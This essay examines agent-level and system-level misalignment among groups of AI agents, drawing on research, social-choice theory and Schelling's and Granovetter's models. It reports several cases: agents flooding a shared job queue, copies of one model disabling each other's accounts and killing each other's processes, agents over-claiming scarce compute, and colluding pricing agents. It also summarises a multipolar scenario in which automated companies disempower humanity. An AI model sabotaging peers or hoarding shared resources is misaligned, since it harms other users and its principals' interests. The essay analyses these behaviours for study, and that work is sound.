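# Agent-level and system-level misalignment in societies of AI

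## Misaligned agents and misaligned systems

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Most research on it has looked at one system at a time. But people increasingly use many AI systems in the same codebases, markets and booking systems, where bad results may come from how the AI systems affect one another. Agent-level misalignment is a fault in an individual system's goals or tendencies. System-level misalignment is a bad joint outcome of many systems that nobody can trace to a bad goal in any one of them, though it can look the same as agent-level misalignment from the outside.

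In a small experiment reported in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked a group of AI agents to manage job queues on a computer system with limited bandwidth. (An AI agent is an AI model given a task and the means to act on it, such as tools, messages or code.) The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they quickly set up background programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. The agents were trying to get their jobs accepted, and nothing in the account suggests that any of them meant to jam the queue.

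The arrangement was at least partly to blame, because it gave the agents no way to take turns. A considerate user of a shared machine would make fewer requests after seeing that it was overloaded, but an agent that did so had no assurance that the others would do the same.

A hypothetical example shows how the arrangement could produce a flood of requests by itself. Suppose ten agents share a queue, each can send either one or 30 requests a second, and the queue picks among the requests at random. If all ten send one, each gets a tenth of the places. If one agent switches to 30, it sends 30 of the 39 requests and gets about 77% of the places. Once all ten have switched, each is back at a tenth, and the queue has to handle 300 requests a second instead of ten. An agent that then goes back to one sends one request in 271 and gets about 0.4% of the places.

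In economic terms, ten agents all asking 30 times a second is an equilibrium, because no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Each extra request creates an externality, a harm or benefit to someone who had no part in the decision, because it lowers the other agents' chances. If the requests also use up bandwidth that the jobs need, the result is a coordination failure, since all ten would do better if they acted together and each asked only once.

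The real queue may not have worked like this. Anthropic does not report how an agent that polled slowly would have fared, so the payoffs are unknown. Anthropic's explanation also rests partly on the agents' similarity, which the arithmetic leaves out. Copies of one model tend to do similar things in similar situations. In another of the company's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of a shared codebase exactly the same name. A group of copies may therefore lack the few members who, in a group of people, would probably ask rarely and wait.

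Blame also depends on the standard the agents are held to. An agent acts on behalf of a principal, which is a person or organisation. Its alignment target is whatever it ought to satisfy, such as the principal's instruction, a published specification of good behaviour, or the welfare of a whole group. An agent that polls constantly is doing roughly what its principal asked if the target is an instruction to get the jobs done, but it falls short if the target is a specification that tells it to respect other users. If the target is the group's interest in a working queue, the agents have failed collectively, whatever one concludes about each of them.

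Researchers have not settled on one definition of alignment. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that aligned agents can still form a misaligned collective. It concedes that the experiments behind this claim define alignment in different ways, and that none of them establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

### Three cases

Agent-level misalignment occurs when an individual model's goals or dispositions depart from the alignment target. Anthropic gives the example of an assistant that is asked for new shoes and, reading the request too literally, orders a pair without regard to size or budget. This failure involves no other AI.

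In system-level misalignment, the joint outcome goes wrong and nobody can trace the failure to a bad goal in any one agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on traffic rules. The researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving conventions, where drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, where they pull to the left. In 40 simulated scenes, the two specialised models failed to clear a path 31 times, while models without the special training failed twice. The researchers more or less built this result in through the training, which also makes it easy to interpret. Both drivers have the same goal of letting the ambulance through, and either rule works if everyone follows it.

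In the mixed case, induced misalignment, the group or its incentives change how individual agents behave. Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The copies began to disable each other's accounts and kill each other's processes. Contradictory instructions triggered the conflict, but sabotaging another agent is misconduct by the agent that does it, not a harmless action that causes damage only in combination with others.

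The job queue case could fit any of these three definitions. If a lone agent would also poll an uncrowded queue 30 times a second, the behavior is a disposition of the model. If agents speed up only because rivals are crowding them out, the group induces the behavior. If each agent's requests were a reasonable way to serve its principal and the jam came from their combined volume, the failure is at the system level. A run with a single agent would help most in distinguishing these cases, but Anthropic's short account doesn't include one.

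### Where the distinction comes from

The idea that harm may come from an arrangement and not from any participant goes back at least to 2019 in AI policy. Analysts at the time sorted the risks of AI into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which a person uses it for bad ends. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which considers how a technology shapes the incentives of everyone around it and how those incentives shape the technology. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent but contested reading, its interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, even though the trains ran as their builders intended.

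A more recent example was Uber's fatal self-driving car crash in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

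Zwetsloot and Dafoe also offered something close to a test, which is to imagine changing one person, such as a careless engineer or a malicious user. Someone who thinks in terms of accidents or misuse expects the risk to fall, but in a structural case it stays about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope got so steep than what set the snow moving. In the imaginary queue, replacing one of the ten agents with a considerate one reduces the traffic only from 300 requests a second to 271. The test fits AI less neatly than it fits people, because retraining a model changes every copy of it. A change that would make little difference in one person can therefore reach a large part of an AI population at once.

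Zwetsloot and Dafoe were mostly concerned with people and states making decisions about AI. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, also considered the number of AI systems involved, distinguishing cases by whether one or several human stakeholders delegate to one or several systems. They observed that most safety research dealt with one human and one AI, an arrangement they expected not to last. Outsiders would want a share in control of any powerful system, its creators might disagree about how to use it, selling copies would be profitable, and competitors would have good reason to build their own. They had far more powerful systems in mind than today's products, but ordinary software has already moved in this direction. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) mentions a tool from the delivery company DoorDash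 that lets several people's agents add to one group cart.

One badly trained agent can cause a whole group of agents to fail, so the number of agents involved does not show where the fault lies. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, drew attention to the question of blame by describing how humanity might die out with no single human or machine responsible. In the story, companies adopt AI software to run their management, and those that hold back fall behind. The automated companies trade increasingly with each other and eventually use up resources that people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch then retells the story with some of the roles changed. In one version the software replaces engineers before managers, and in another the banks automate instead of being bypassed, but the ending stays the same. Critch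 calls the process "agent-agnostic" because it does not much matter who carries out which step. The outcome can be explained by what each company did or by the competitive pressure on all of them, and Critch holds that these explanations are compatible, as chemistry and biology are compatible accounts of a human body.

The story may not be an example of pure system-level failure. Each company in it pursues something like maximum production, and it is not obvious why a company whose AI really served its shareholders would continue until they had nothing to drink. Perhaps each AI in the story is misaligned. A defender of the system-level reading can answer that each board, afraid of falling behind, would order its AI to move faster and consult less, so the AI would weaken the board's control by obeying it. The essay does not describe individual decisions in enough detail to settle this. The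 same dispute applies to later arguments about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over economic and political roles.

Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, organized the scattered concerns into a taxonomy in 2025. They sort failures by what the agents want and by whether their cooperation is wanted. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal, like the two drivers. Conflict, which they define broadly, is any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. Collusion is cooperation between agents that are supposed to compete, as when sellers fix prices. They exclude risks that would arise in essentially the same way with a single AI. One of their examples is an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user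 can choose later, which serves the user but inconveniences everyone else.

This scheme takes the agents' goals largely as given. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* that being in a group can itself pull agents away from human values, for instance through excessive conformity or deference to a dominant agent. This is the induced case. Their position paper drew more on social science than on experiments with AI. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provided experimental support in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, which compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 business and software tasks. The teams met the business goals better but followed specifications of ethical behaviour less well, in part because agents working on a narrow piece of the problem dropped the ethical constraints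 that applied to the whole.

### Retraining a model or changing the rules

Distinguishing agent-level from system-level misalignment matters because they need different fixes, usually by different people. A developer can retrain a model, while the operator of a queue, market or codebase can change the rules that govern how models interact.

Suppose five of the ten agents in the imaginary queue run on one company's model, and the company retrains it to send only one request a second. Those five agents' combined share of the places falls from half to about 3%, and their principals would probably switch to another company's agents. If the operator of the queue instead counts only one request per agent per second, every agent gets a tenth of the places however fast it polls, and no model has to change. But the rule works only as long as the agents do not get around it, for example by registering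 under several names, and whether they would try depends on their dispositions.

Some experimental evidence bears on the choice. In a simulation from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents competed for a limited supply of computing power and requested too much, a tragedy of the commons in which each user gains by taking more and the shared resource suffers. The loss was 1 − (20/*T*)², where *T* is the total the agents requested, so a total of 20 caused no loss and a total of 40 caused a loss of three quarters. The agents saw the allocations and losses every round but kept requesting too much. The researchers then rewrote the agents' standing instructions. Telling agents to put the system's rules ahead of the quality of their own work, or to merge the two aims, raised efficiency compared with telling them to put their own work first, but neither instruction removed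 the problem. The experiment tested only changes to instructions, and retraining, which goes deeper, might do more.

Paliskara and colleagues tested changes to how agents were organized. In four simulated settings, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Naming a team leader and stating priorities clearly improved results where agents shared a budget. For group food orders, blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than running them again. Changing the rules, like retraining the model, is not a single remedy, because these fixes were specific to their settings.

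*Institutional AI* (2026) goes further than these results, arguing that even perfectly aligned agents can fail because of how they are organised, and that safety work should therefore shift from the model level to the system level. That may be true, but model developers still have plenty to do. When Anthropic set copies of a model to the conflicting rewriting jobs, most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while nearly all runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce under the same rules. For the job queue, Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on how to share, and expects its success to depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the underlying model is to collaborate.

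## What it means to call a group of AI systems misaligned

An assistant that works for one person has a fairly clear alignment target, which is what that person asked for or would have wanted. A group of AI agents may have no such target. The ten agents in the imaginary queue work for ten principals, each of whom wants a job run, and nobody gave the group itself any instructions. Anyone who calls the group misaligned has to choose a standard for it, and researchers have chosen quite different ones.

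### The standards in use

One approach judges what a team produces by a standard written for single models. Shen and colleagues did this to compare teams of agents with single agents. In their main experiments, they used Claude models, which Anthropic trains to follow a published constitution, and counted departures from that constitution as misalignment. They also measured business success, because a team could avoid violations by doing nothing. Since single agents and teams face the same test, a consistent gap between them suggests that the way the team works is responsible. The researchers call this one of many possible measures and do not claim that it captures ethics more broadly. A standard written for single models may also give little guidance on faults that only a group can have, such as a queue jammed by agents whose individual requests are harmless. It also does not settle how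 a group should behave when its members come from developers with different specifications.

When agents share a task, the task can serve as the standard. In the ambulance experiment, both driving models had the goal of letting the ambulance through, so they failed by their own standard when they blocked it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, by Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, cites an experiment by Nakamura and colleagues in which private communication could lead agents with a common cooperative objective to pursue conflicting goals and do worse as a group. But a team that efficiently carries out a harmful task also meets this standard, so meeting it doesn't show that a team is acting morally. Nandi and Eliott (2025) warn in *Misalignment Mosaic* that observers easily mistake coordination for cooperation and take cooperation as a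 sign of good morals.

A third standard comes from the group's own behaviour. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo et al., 2026) studies populations of agents that run on the same model and choose between two opinions. It treats the opinion a population settles on after starting evenly split as the population's natural position. The population is collectively misaligned if a large enough initial majority for the other opinion makes it settle on that one instead. This standard clearly measures how far conformity can move a group, but not whether the natural position is any good. If the models lean towards a prejudice when left alone, a population that abandons the prejudice through conformity counts as misaligned.

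When agents serve different people, a natural measure seems to be how well those people do. Delegation games, which are formal models in which each principal leaves its choices to an agent, use the principals' welfare as this measure. But it is hard to combine the interests of several principals. Suppose one outcome is worth 5 to each of two principals, and another is worth 9 to the first and 2 to the second. The second outcome has the higher total but leaves the second principal worse off. One way to avoid adding up welfare is to count an outcome as a failure only if someone could gain at nobody's expense, which Hammond and colleagues call conflict. Neither of these two outcomes is then a failure compared with the other, so the standard cannot rank them.

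A standard based on principals' welfare also leaves out everyone who is not a principal. If the agents of all the sellers in a market raise prices together, every principal gains, but the buyers pay more.

The broadest standard is what people want from their institutions, such as courts, markets and public agencies. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that the most serious AI safety failure may be a gradual loss of the means by which people and institutions notice, contest and correct errors, rather than one catastrophic output. On this account, dangerous industries never eliminate mistakes but stay safe because they keep ways of reporting and recovering from them. Großmann describes how agents could overwhelm such an institution. A public body that accepts comments or applications relies on the effort of writing one to keep the number manageable. If thousands of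 agents each submit a reasonable comment for their principals, every principal gets what it asked for, but the body can no longer read everything it receives. This standard includes outsiders, whom a standard based on principals' welfare leaves out, but it is much harder to apply. People disagree about what institutions are for, and an agency may become slower for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Measuring conflict between goals

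*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measures a group's misalignment by how much its members' goals conflict, without setting a target for the group. The result depends on the population, which may include people as well as AI systems, and on the problem area, such as grocery shopping. Within one area, misalignment is the probability that two randomly chosen members hold incompatible goals.

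If any two different goals exclude each other, misalignment is the share of pairs whose members hold different goals. In a group of *n* agents where *a* hold one goal and the other *b* hold a second, this share is 2*ab*/(*n*(*n* − 1)). Ten agents split five against five score 50/90, or about 0.56. A nine-to-one split scores 0.2, and full agreement scores zero. In a large population divided evenly among *k* goals, the score is close to (*k* − 1)/*k*, which is one half for two goals and three quarters for four.

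Most goals conflict only partly, and agents care about some areas more than others. The full model therefore gives each pair of goals a conflict value between 0 and 1. It then multiplies this value by the square root of the product of the two agents' weights, which express how much each cares about the area. Kierans and colleagues illustrate this with a customer, a shop and the shop's recommender system. When the customer buys food, all three have roughly compatible goals, and every conflict value is 0.1. When the customer browses household goods late at night, trying not to buy on impulse, the conflict with the recommender system rises to 0.9. After weighting, average misalignment is 0.09 for food and 0.42 for household goods, or 0.26 overall. The recommender system is much better aligned with the customer on food than on household goods, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is aligned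 without specifying the area.

The choice of population matters as much. Ten selling agents that all want high prices score zero. Adding ten buyers with exactly the opposite goal raises the score for all twenty to 200/380, or about 0.53, even though the sellers' goals are the same. So the model can be used to account for outsiders whom a standard based on the principals' welfare leaves out, but only if they are included in the population.

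However, the score depends only on goals, so it can miss system-level misalignment, which is about results. The two drivers who block the ambulance have the same goal and would score zero, which means perfect alignment in this model. The ten agents in the queue would get the same score whether they sent one request a second or 30, because their goals would be the same.

Averaging over problem areas can also hide the area that matters most. In a second example, a self-driving car meets a pedestrian. Both want to avoid a collision, but their ways of avoiding it may conflict, for instance if both swerve to the same side. With the paper's weights and complete conflict, their misalignment score is about 0.70 on avoiding a collision, but averaging in seven less important areas, such as stop signs, lowers the score to about 0.21. The researchers chose the conflict values in these examples themselves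 and leave open how to learn the goals of real agents.

### Groups with goals of their own

These standards all come from outside the group. A group that had a goal of its own could also be misaligned in much the same way as a single model, if that goal were wrong.

Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether groups can want anything. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, Christian List holds that some can. On his account, an intentional agent represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both. People meet these conditions, and so, he argues, do some robots, companies, courts and states. He reasons that if the best explanation of what something does requires attributing goals to it, that is a provisional reason to believe it has them, just as physicists' need for gravity is a reason to believe in gravity. Economists, for example, explain what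 firms do by treating them as pursuing profit, and scholars of international relations explain the Cold War as a contest between two states with aims.

The argument covers only groups that are agents, meaning those whose overall behaviour can't be explained without the group's own goals. The pedestrians on a street at some moment are not an agent, since treating them as one explains nothing. On List's view, workers on strike are not one either, because the decisions remain with the individuals, even though they act together and share an intention. Members of a group agent may still disagree bitterly about what it should do.

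Others are much less willing to attribute intentions to groups. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) contrasts List's position with the view that a collection of people has only "as if" intentions, either by analogy with a person or because a legal system treats it that way.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, offer a test that does not require settling this dispute. They treat a group as an agent if we can correctly predict its behaviour, including after someone intervenes, by modelling it as rationally pursuing a goal. Any object would pass if we could model it with a goal that all outcomes satisfy equally, so they call a group a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour also changes with its circumstances. List would count passing such a test as evidence of agency, but not as what makes a group an agent.

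The smallest example Jørgensen and colleagues give is a common design for a learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The actor therefore maximises predicted reward and the critic maximises accuracy, so neither maximises reward itself. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it is nevertheless correct to model the pair as a single agent that maximises reward. This matters for safety because a standard analysis of each part finds no incentive to manipulate the world around it, but the pair has one.

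They then simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, each country voting on how much to pollute. They changed how much citizens valued pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as one agent. When each country chose the median of its citizens' preferred levels, this method had 89% less error than a forecast of no change. Under the more elaborate Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, it had 95% less. When a randomly drawn citizen decided for everyone, it had 9% more. The method assumed a particular form for each country's goal, so another kind of goal might still fit in this last case. But the voters came from the same model each time, and how much a country resembled an agent depended heavily on the voting rule.

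By either account, the agents in the queue are probably not a group agent with the goal of jamming it. If the operator added enough capacity to run every job at once, agents that only wanted their jobs accepted would have no reason to keep flooding the queue, while a group that aimed to jam it would look for another way to do so. Calling this group misaligned can only mean that its results fall short of someone else's standard.

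*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that highly capable agents could form group agents, such as fully automated corporations, with beliefs and goals distinct from those of their members. Such groups might be designed by developers or emerge from a market in which specialised AI services come to depend on each other. For now this is a conjecture.

### The discursive dilemma

A group's view can differ from its members' views without any of them being confused or dishonest. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) starts from a puzzle about courts with several judges that also applies to AI agents. Suppose three agents are deciding whether to deploy a change to a customer database. They agree that they should deploy it only if it is safe and the principal has authorised it. Agent A believes both conditions are met. Agent B believes the change is safe but not authorised, and Agent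 C believes it is authorised but not safe.

| | Safe? | Authorised? | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

This is an example of the discursive dilemma, in which each agent's answers are consistent but the majority's are not. Two of the three agents think the change is safe, two think it is authorised, and two think the team should not deploy it. If the team votes directly on whether to deploy, it holds the change back. If it votes on safety and authorisation separately and draws its conclusion from the results, it deploys the change over the objections of B and C.

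A group can even reach a decision that every member opposes. List and Pettit also describe three workers who own a company together and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises. If they vote on each premise separately, all three pass by two votes to one, and the company gives up the pay rise although every worker is against it. If three AI agents reached a harmful decision this way, a developer who tested each agent alone would find that it declined to make that decision.

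A better voting rule will not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can meet three modest conditions and always give the group a complete and consistent set of judgments that includes everything that follows from them. The three conditions are accepting any combination of rational individual views, treating all members alike, and treating all propositions alike.

Groups therefore have to give something up. They can vote on premises first, which treats propositions unequally, or let one member decide, as an AI team with a lead agent might, which treats members unequally. A group can also require a larger majority, but then it will sometimes reach no view at all. With three linked propositions, a group avoids contradiction if it accepts only those with more than two thirds of the votes. A team of three would then need unanimity, and A, B and C would agree on nothing.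 The dilemma also disappears if members' views are similar enough or line up along a single spectrum. That may happen often among copies of one model, though copies given different parts of a problem can still disagree.

The theorem is about judgments, but List draws the same lesson for a group's desires and preferences. These can depend entirely on the members' attitudes and still differ from those of most members, or in extreme cases all of them, on a given issue. A group can therefore have a bad aim that none of its members has.

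It also affects who should answer for the result. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but no individual bore legal responsibility in proportion to the harm. List proposes holding the company itself responsible, along with anyone who knowingly carried out its actions, authorised them or designed the organisation. For the three agents and their database, the obvious person to answer for the result is whoever decided that the agents should vote on the premises.

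### Choosing the target beforehand

With so many standards available, an observer can wait until something goes wrong and then pick one that the group has failed. Großmann objects to this practice. Some people use "misaligned" for behaviour that departs from a specified target, and others for behaviour that turns out to do harm. He argues that the second use can explain almost any bad result, because intentions are hard to observe and, unless someone has specified them in advance, an observer can say afterwards that the result was unintended. A claim of misalignment then cannot be tested. Results are also unreliable evidence, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none.

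Großmann's example is an AI system that invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of the time, the system would probably count as aligned. If Transformers later contributed to a disaster, the system would become misaligned after the fact under a standard based on consequences, and it is unclear how many years to wait before judging it. Negligence law avoids this problem by judging people on what they could have known when they acted. He wants AI to be judged the same way, against a target fixed beforehand.

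Several of the standards in use can be set before a group is tested. Anthropic published its constitution before anyone tested teams against it, and De Marzo and colleagues can establish a population's natural position before giving the other side a majority. The principals' welfare can also serve as a standard if someone writes down in advance whose interests count and over what period. What people want from institutions is the hardest standard to set in advance, because people often notice that they relied on something only after it has stopped working.

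One can reply that some harms appear only in outcomes, so a standard that ignores outcomes will miss them. Großmann himself gives a good example, from work by Ensign and colleagues on software that directs police patrols. More police in an area record more crime there, so the software sends still more police. This loop can run out of control even if the records accurately reflect the crime rate wherever police go. Each decision follows the instruction to patrol where recorded crime is highest, so someone who checked the decisions one by one would find nothing wrong. The fault is visible only in where the patrols end up after many rounds.

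This reply is right about outcomes but does not defeat the objection, because a target set beforehand can be about outcomes. A city could require that patrols stay roughly in proportion to an independent estimate of crime, such as a survey of victims. The operator of a job queue could require that at least one request in ten succeed, and Anthropic's real queue would clearly have missed that target. Since one bad result may be bad luck, it helps to repeat the test and include a comparison, as the ambulance experiment did.

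A fixed target can still go out of date. Großmann points out that AI systems may change the values by which people judge them, for instance if daily contact with AI makes people more willing to let it act on its own. People must then either keep a target based on standards they have given up or update it to standards that the AI helped to create.

Großmann would not treat a harm that nobody thought to rule out as proof of misalignment. He still takes such harms seriously, and he wants developers and institutions to keep watching the effects of AI after deployment. It seems reasonable to follow him, call the first case a harm, and then write a target that later systems can fail. But this means the first failure of a new kind never counts as misalignment, however bad it is, and some institutions might not survive it to set a target for later systems.

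## Models in which mild individual motives produce extreme group outcomes

In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling and the sociologist Mark Granovetter built simple models in which people with moderate motives produce extreme group outcomes. In these models, a group can badly miss its target even though none of its members wanted it to.

Schelling named the general programme in his book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978). Micromotives are what individuals want when they choose where to sit or live, and macrobehaviour is the pattern their choices add up to. The method is to state the motives and how one person's choice changes the next person's situation, then work out where the process stops. Schelling's best-known example is residential segregation. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, his other examples included applause, jaywalking, bank runs and attendance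 at faculty seminars.

### Schelling's sorting model

*Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971) describes a model that anyone can run with a sheet of paper and two kinds of coin. Schelling placed 138 residents of two colours at random on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving about a third of the squares empty. A resident's neighbours are the occupants of the eight surrounding squares, and every resident wants at least half of them to share its colour. Residents with fewer than that move, one at a time, to the nearest empty square that meets this demand. No resident tries to predict what the others will do, and the process ends when all of them are content.

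Each move can make other residents want to move. Suppose a blue resident has six neighbours, three of them blue, which is just enough to keep the resident content. If one blue neighbour leaves, two out of five remain, or 40%, and the resident now wants to move as well. If a red resident had arrived instead, three out of seven would be blue, or 43%, with the same effect. A blue resident who moves to a mostly blue area also makes the blue residents there less likely to leave.

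At the start of Schelling's run, 43 residents were discontent. By the end, the average share of neighbours who were the same colour had risen from 46% to about four-fifths for one colour and from 53% to about five-sixths for the other. The proportion of residents with no neighbour of the other colour rose from about 10% to 40%. When he moved the same residents in a different order, this proportion reached two-thirds.

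An integrated neighbourhood could have met the residents' demands. Leaving aside the empty squares, a checkerboard pattern would give everyone exactly half like neighbours, and so would alternating diagonal lines. But residents who move one at a time, each looking only at their own surroundings, do not arrive at such patterns. Complete segregation is also an equilibrium, because residents who would happily live in a mixed area if others of their colour joined them will not move there first.

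The amount of sorting in Schelling's model depends heavily on what share of like neighbours the residents demand, so not every mild preference has a dramatic effect. When Schelling lowered the demand to about a third, there was only slight sorting, with like neighbours outnumbering unlike ones by less than 1.5 to one. At a half, the ratio was above four to one. He explained that the ratio rises steeply because a higher demand makes more residents discontent at the start, sends each mover to a place with more of its own colour, and causes each move to dislodge more residents who had been content.

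### Whether the residents' preference is to blame

One could argue that the segregation in Schelling's model results from an agent-level fault, a small one that every resident shares. Residents would not move if none of them cared about their neighbours' colour, and stronger demands produce more segregation.

The residents' preference is part of the cause, but they do not seek segregation. They would have stayed put in a mixed pattern, and they end up with far more like neighbours than they asked for. Schelling also tried a version in which residents had nothing against the other colour. Each wanted three residents like itself in the eight surrounding squares and treated a neighbour of the other colour the same as an empty square. The two colours still separated as a by-product of residents seeking their own kind, and like neighbours came to just over 75% of the total.

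Different motives can prevent segregation. When Schelling gave residents both a minimum and a maximum number of neighbours like themselves, such as three to six out of eight, mixed patterns formed. These patterns took many more moves to settle, and more residents may have been impossible to satisfy.

Whether segregation caused by AI agents is an agent-level or a system-level failure depends on the alignment target. Suppose people use AI assistants to choose their homes. If assistants are required to ignore race, an assistant that insists on at least half the neighbours being of its user's race is itself misaligned, and the combined choices of many such assistants magnify the fault. If assistants may respect a user's wish not to be in a local minority, none of them has a bad goal, and the resulting segregation is a system-level failure. In either case, a developer who tested one assistant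 would find a mild preference and learn little about how segregated the city would become.

### Granovetter's threshold model

On Schelling's board, everyone of one colour has the same preference. In Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the outcome depends mainly on differences between people. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person does. In a riot, the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, so a cautious person joins only after many others have. Granovetter suggested applying the model to strikes, new inventions and people waiting to leave a boring lecture.

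In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody else would join, because everyone else would need at least two others to be rioting first.

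The average threshold is 49.5 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second. Yet Granovetter remarked that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of the typical person's motives.

In general, let *r*(*t*) be the share of people acting at step *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the share whose threshold is *x* or less. Then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)), and the process stops when it reaches a share *r* for which *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the altered crowd, the 1% of people with a threshold of 0 are the only ones with a threshold of 1% or less, so the process stops at 1%.

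Granovetter found similar jumps when he gave 100 people thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25 and varied the standard deviation. As the standard deviation rose towards 12.2, the number of rioters rose gradually to about six. Just beyond that point, it jumped to nearly 100. A wider spread gives more people low thresholds, and eventually enough of them riot to set off the large group with thresholds near the average.

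These crowds are a difficult case for Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, under which a structural risk stays about the same when one person is replaced. Here, replacing the person with threshold 1 can reduce a riot of 100 people to one person breaking a window. But it would be odd to blame the riot on that person, because many others were just as necessary. If someone with threshold 51 had replaced the person with threshold 50, the riot would have stopped at 50 people.

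### What these models establish

Models like these show that mild individual motives can produce an extreme group outcome, and by what steps. A single such model refutes the claim that extreme outcomes must come from extreme motives, but it is not enough to explain any particular city or riot. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) makes this point about Schelling's model, which shows that segregation could result from preferences alone, not that segregation in real cities does.

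Schelling left out organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and acknowledged that both might matter more than the individual choices he studied. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online notebook entry, calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation arose in America. To show that Schelling's process segregated a real neighbourhood, a researcher would have to find out what the residents wanted and how they moved, and rule out other causes, such as landlords turning people away.

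How often such outcomes occur depends on the actual distribution of motives, which is an input to the models. Granovetter considered a hypothetical city where every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common and crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of these crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0%, so nothing happens. Another 14% contain exactly one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1%, so only that person riots. At most one person riots in about half of the crowds, while larger riots may break out in others from the same city.

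Larger cascades are harder to estimate. *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (2026) explains that counting the people with low thresholds is not enough, because those thresholds must also be spaced so that the cascade can pass through every stage. Granovetter's altered crowd has 50 people with thresholds below 50, yet its cascade stops at one person. Tang and Törnberg (2026) consider simulations built from individual decision rules more scientifically valuable for explanation than for prediction.

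### Language models on Schelling's board

Schelling's sorting works when everyone of a colour has the same preference, so the tendency of copies of one AI model to behave alike does not prevent it. Several research groups have now run Schelling's model with language models making some or all of the decisions.

*Observing Micromotives and Macrobehavior of Large Language Models* (Cheng, Qu and colleagues, 2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to act as a resident of a given age group, sex, race or religion and rate their willingness to move as the share of similar neighbours varied. The study turned the average ratings into moving rules for 360 simulated residents, and the rules from every model led to substantial segregation. Claude refused to rate racial groups, so it supplied no rule for them. On an existing test of bias, where higher scores are better, GPT-4o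 scored between 73% and 91% and the older GPT-3.5-turbo between 34% and 60%, but their segregation scores in the simulation were almost the same, at 0.292 and 0.289.

The set-up supplied much of the motive, which weakens this result as an example of better individuals without a better group. The prompts told the models to judge only by the neighbours' demographic group, because otherwise the models brought in other considerations. With less structured prompts, they answered more or less at random and no meaningful segregation appeared. Cheng and colleagues also mixed residents who followed GPT-4o's rule with residents who moved at random, and segregation disappeared once about 60% moved at random. Real people do not choose their homes at random, so that figure does not predict how many people could safely take an AI's advice.

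Other runs mainly show that language models can carry out Schelling's rule. In *SocioVerse2* (2026), the original rule had residents demand that three-eighths of their neighbours be like them. Residents run by a language model were all content by step 12, much as under that rule. When the prompts added considerations such as the cost of moving and the resident's patience, the process took until step 18 but ended in the same segregated pattern. In a run from *Eco3S* (2026), the average share of similar neighbours rose from 53% to 75%.

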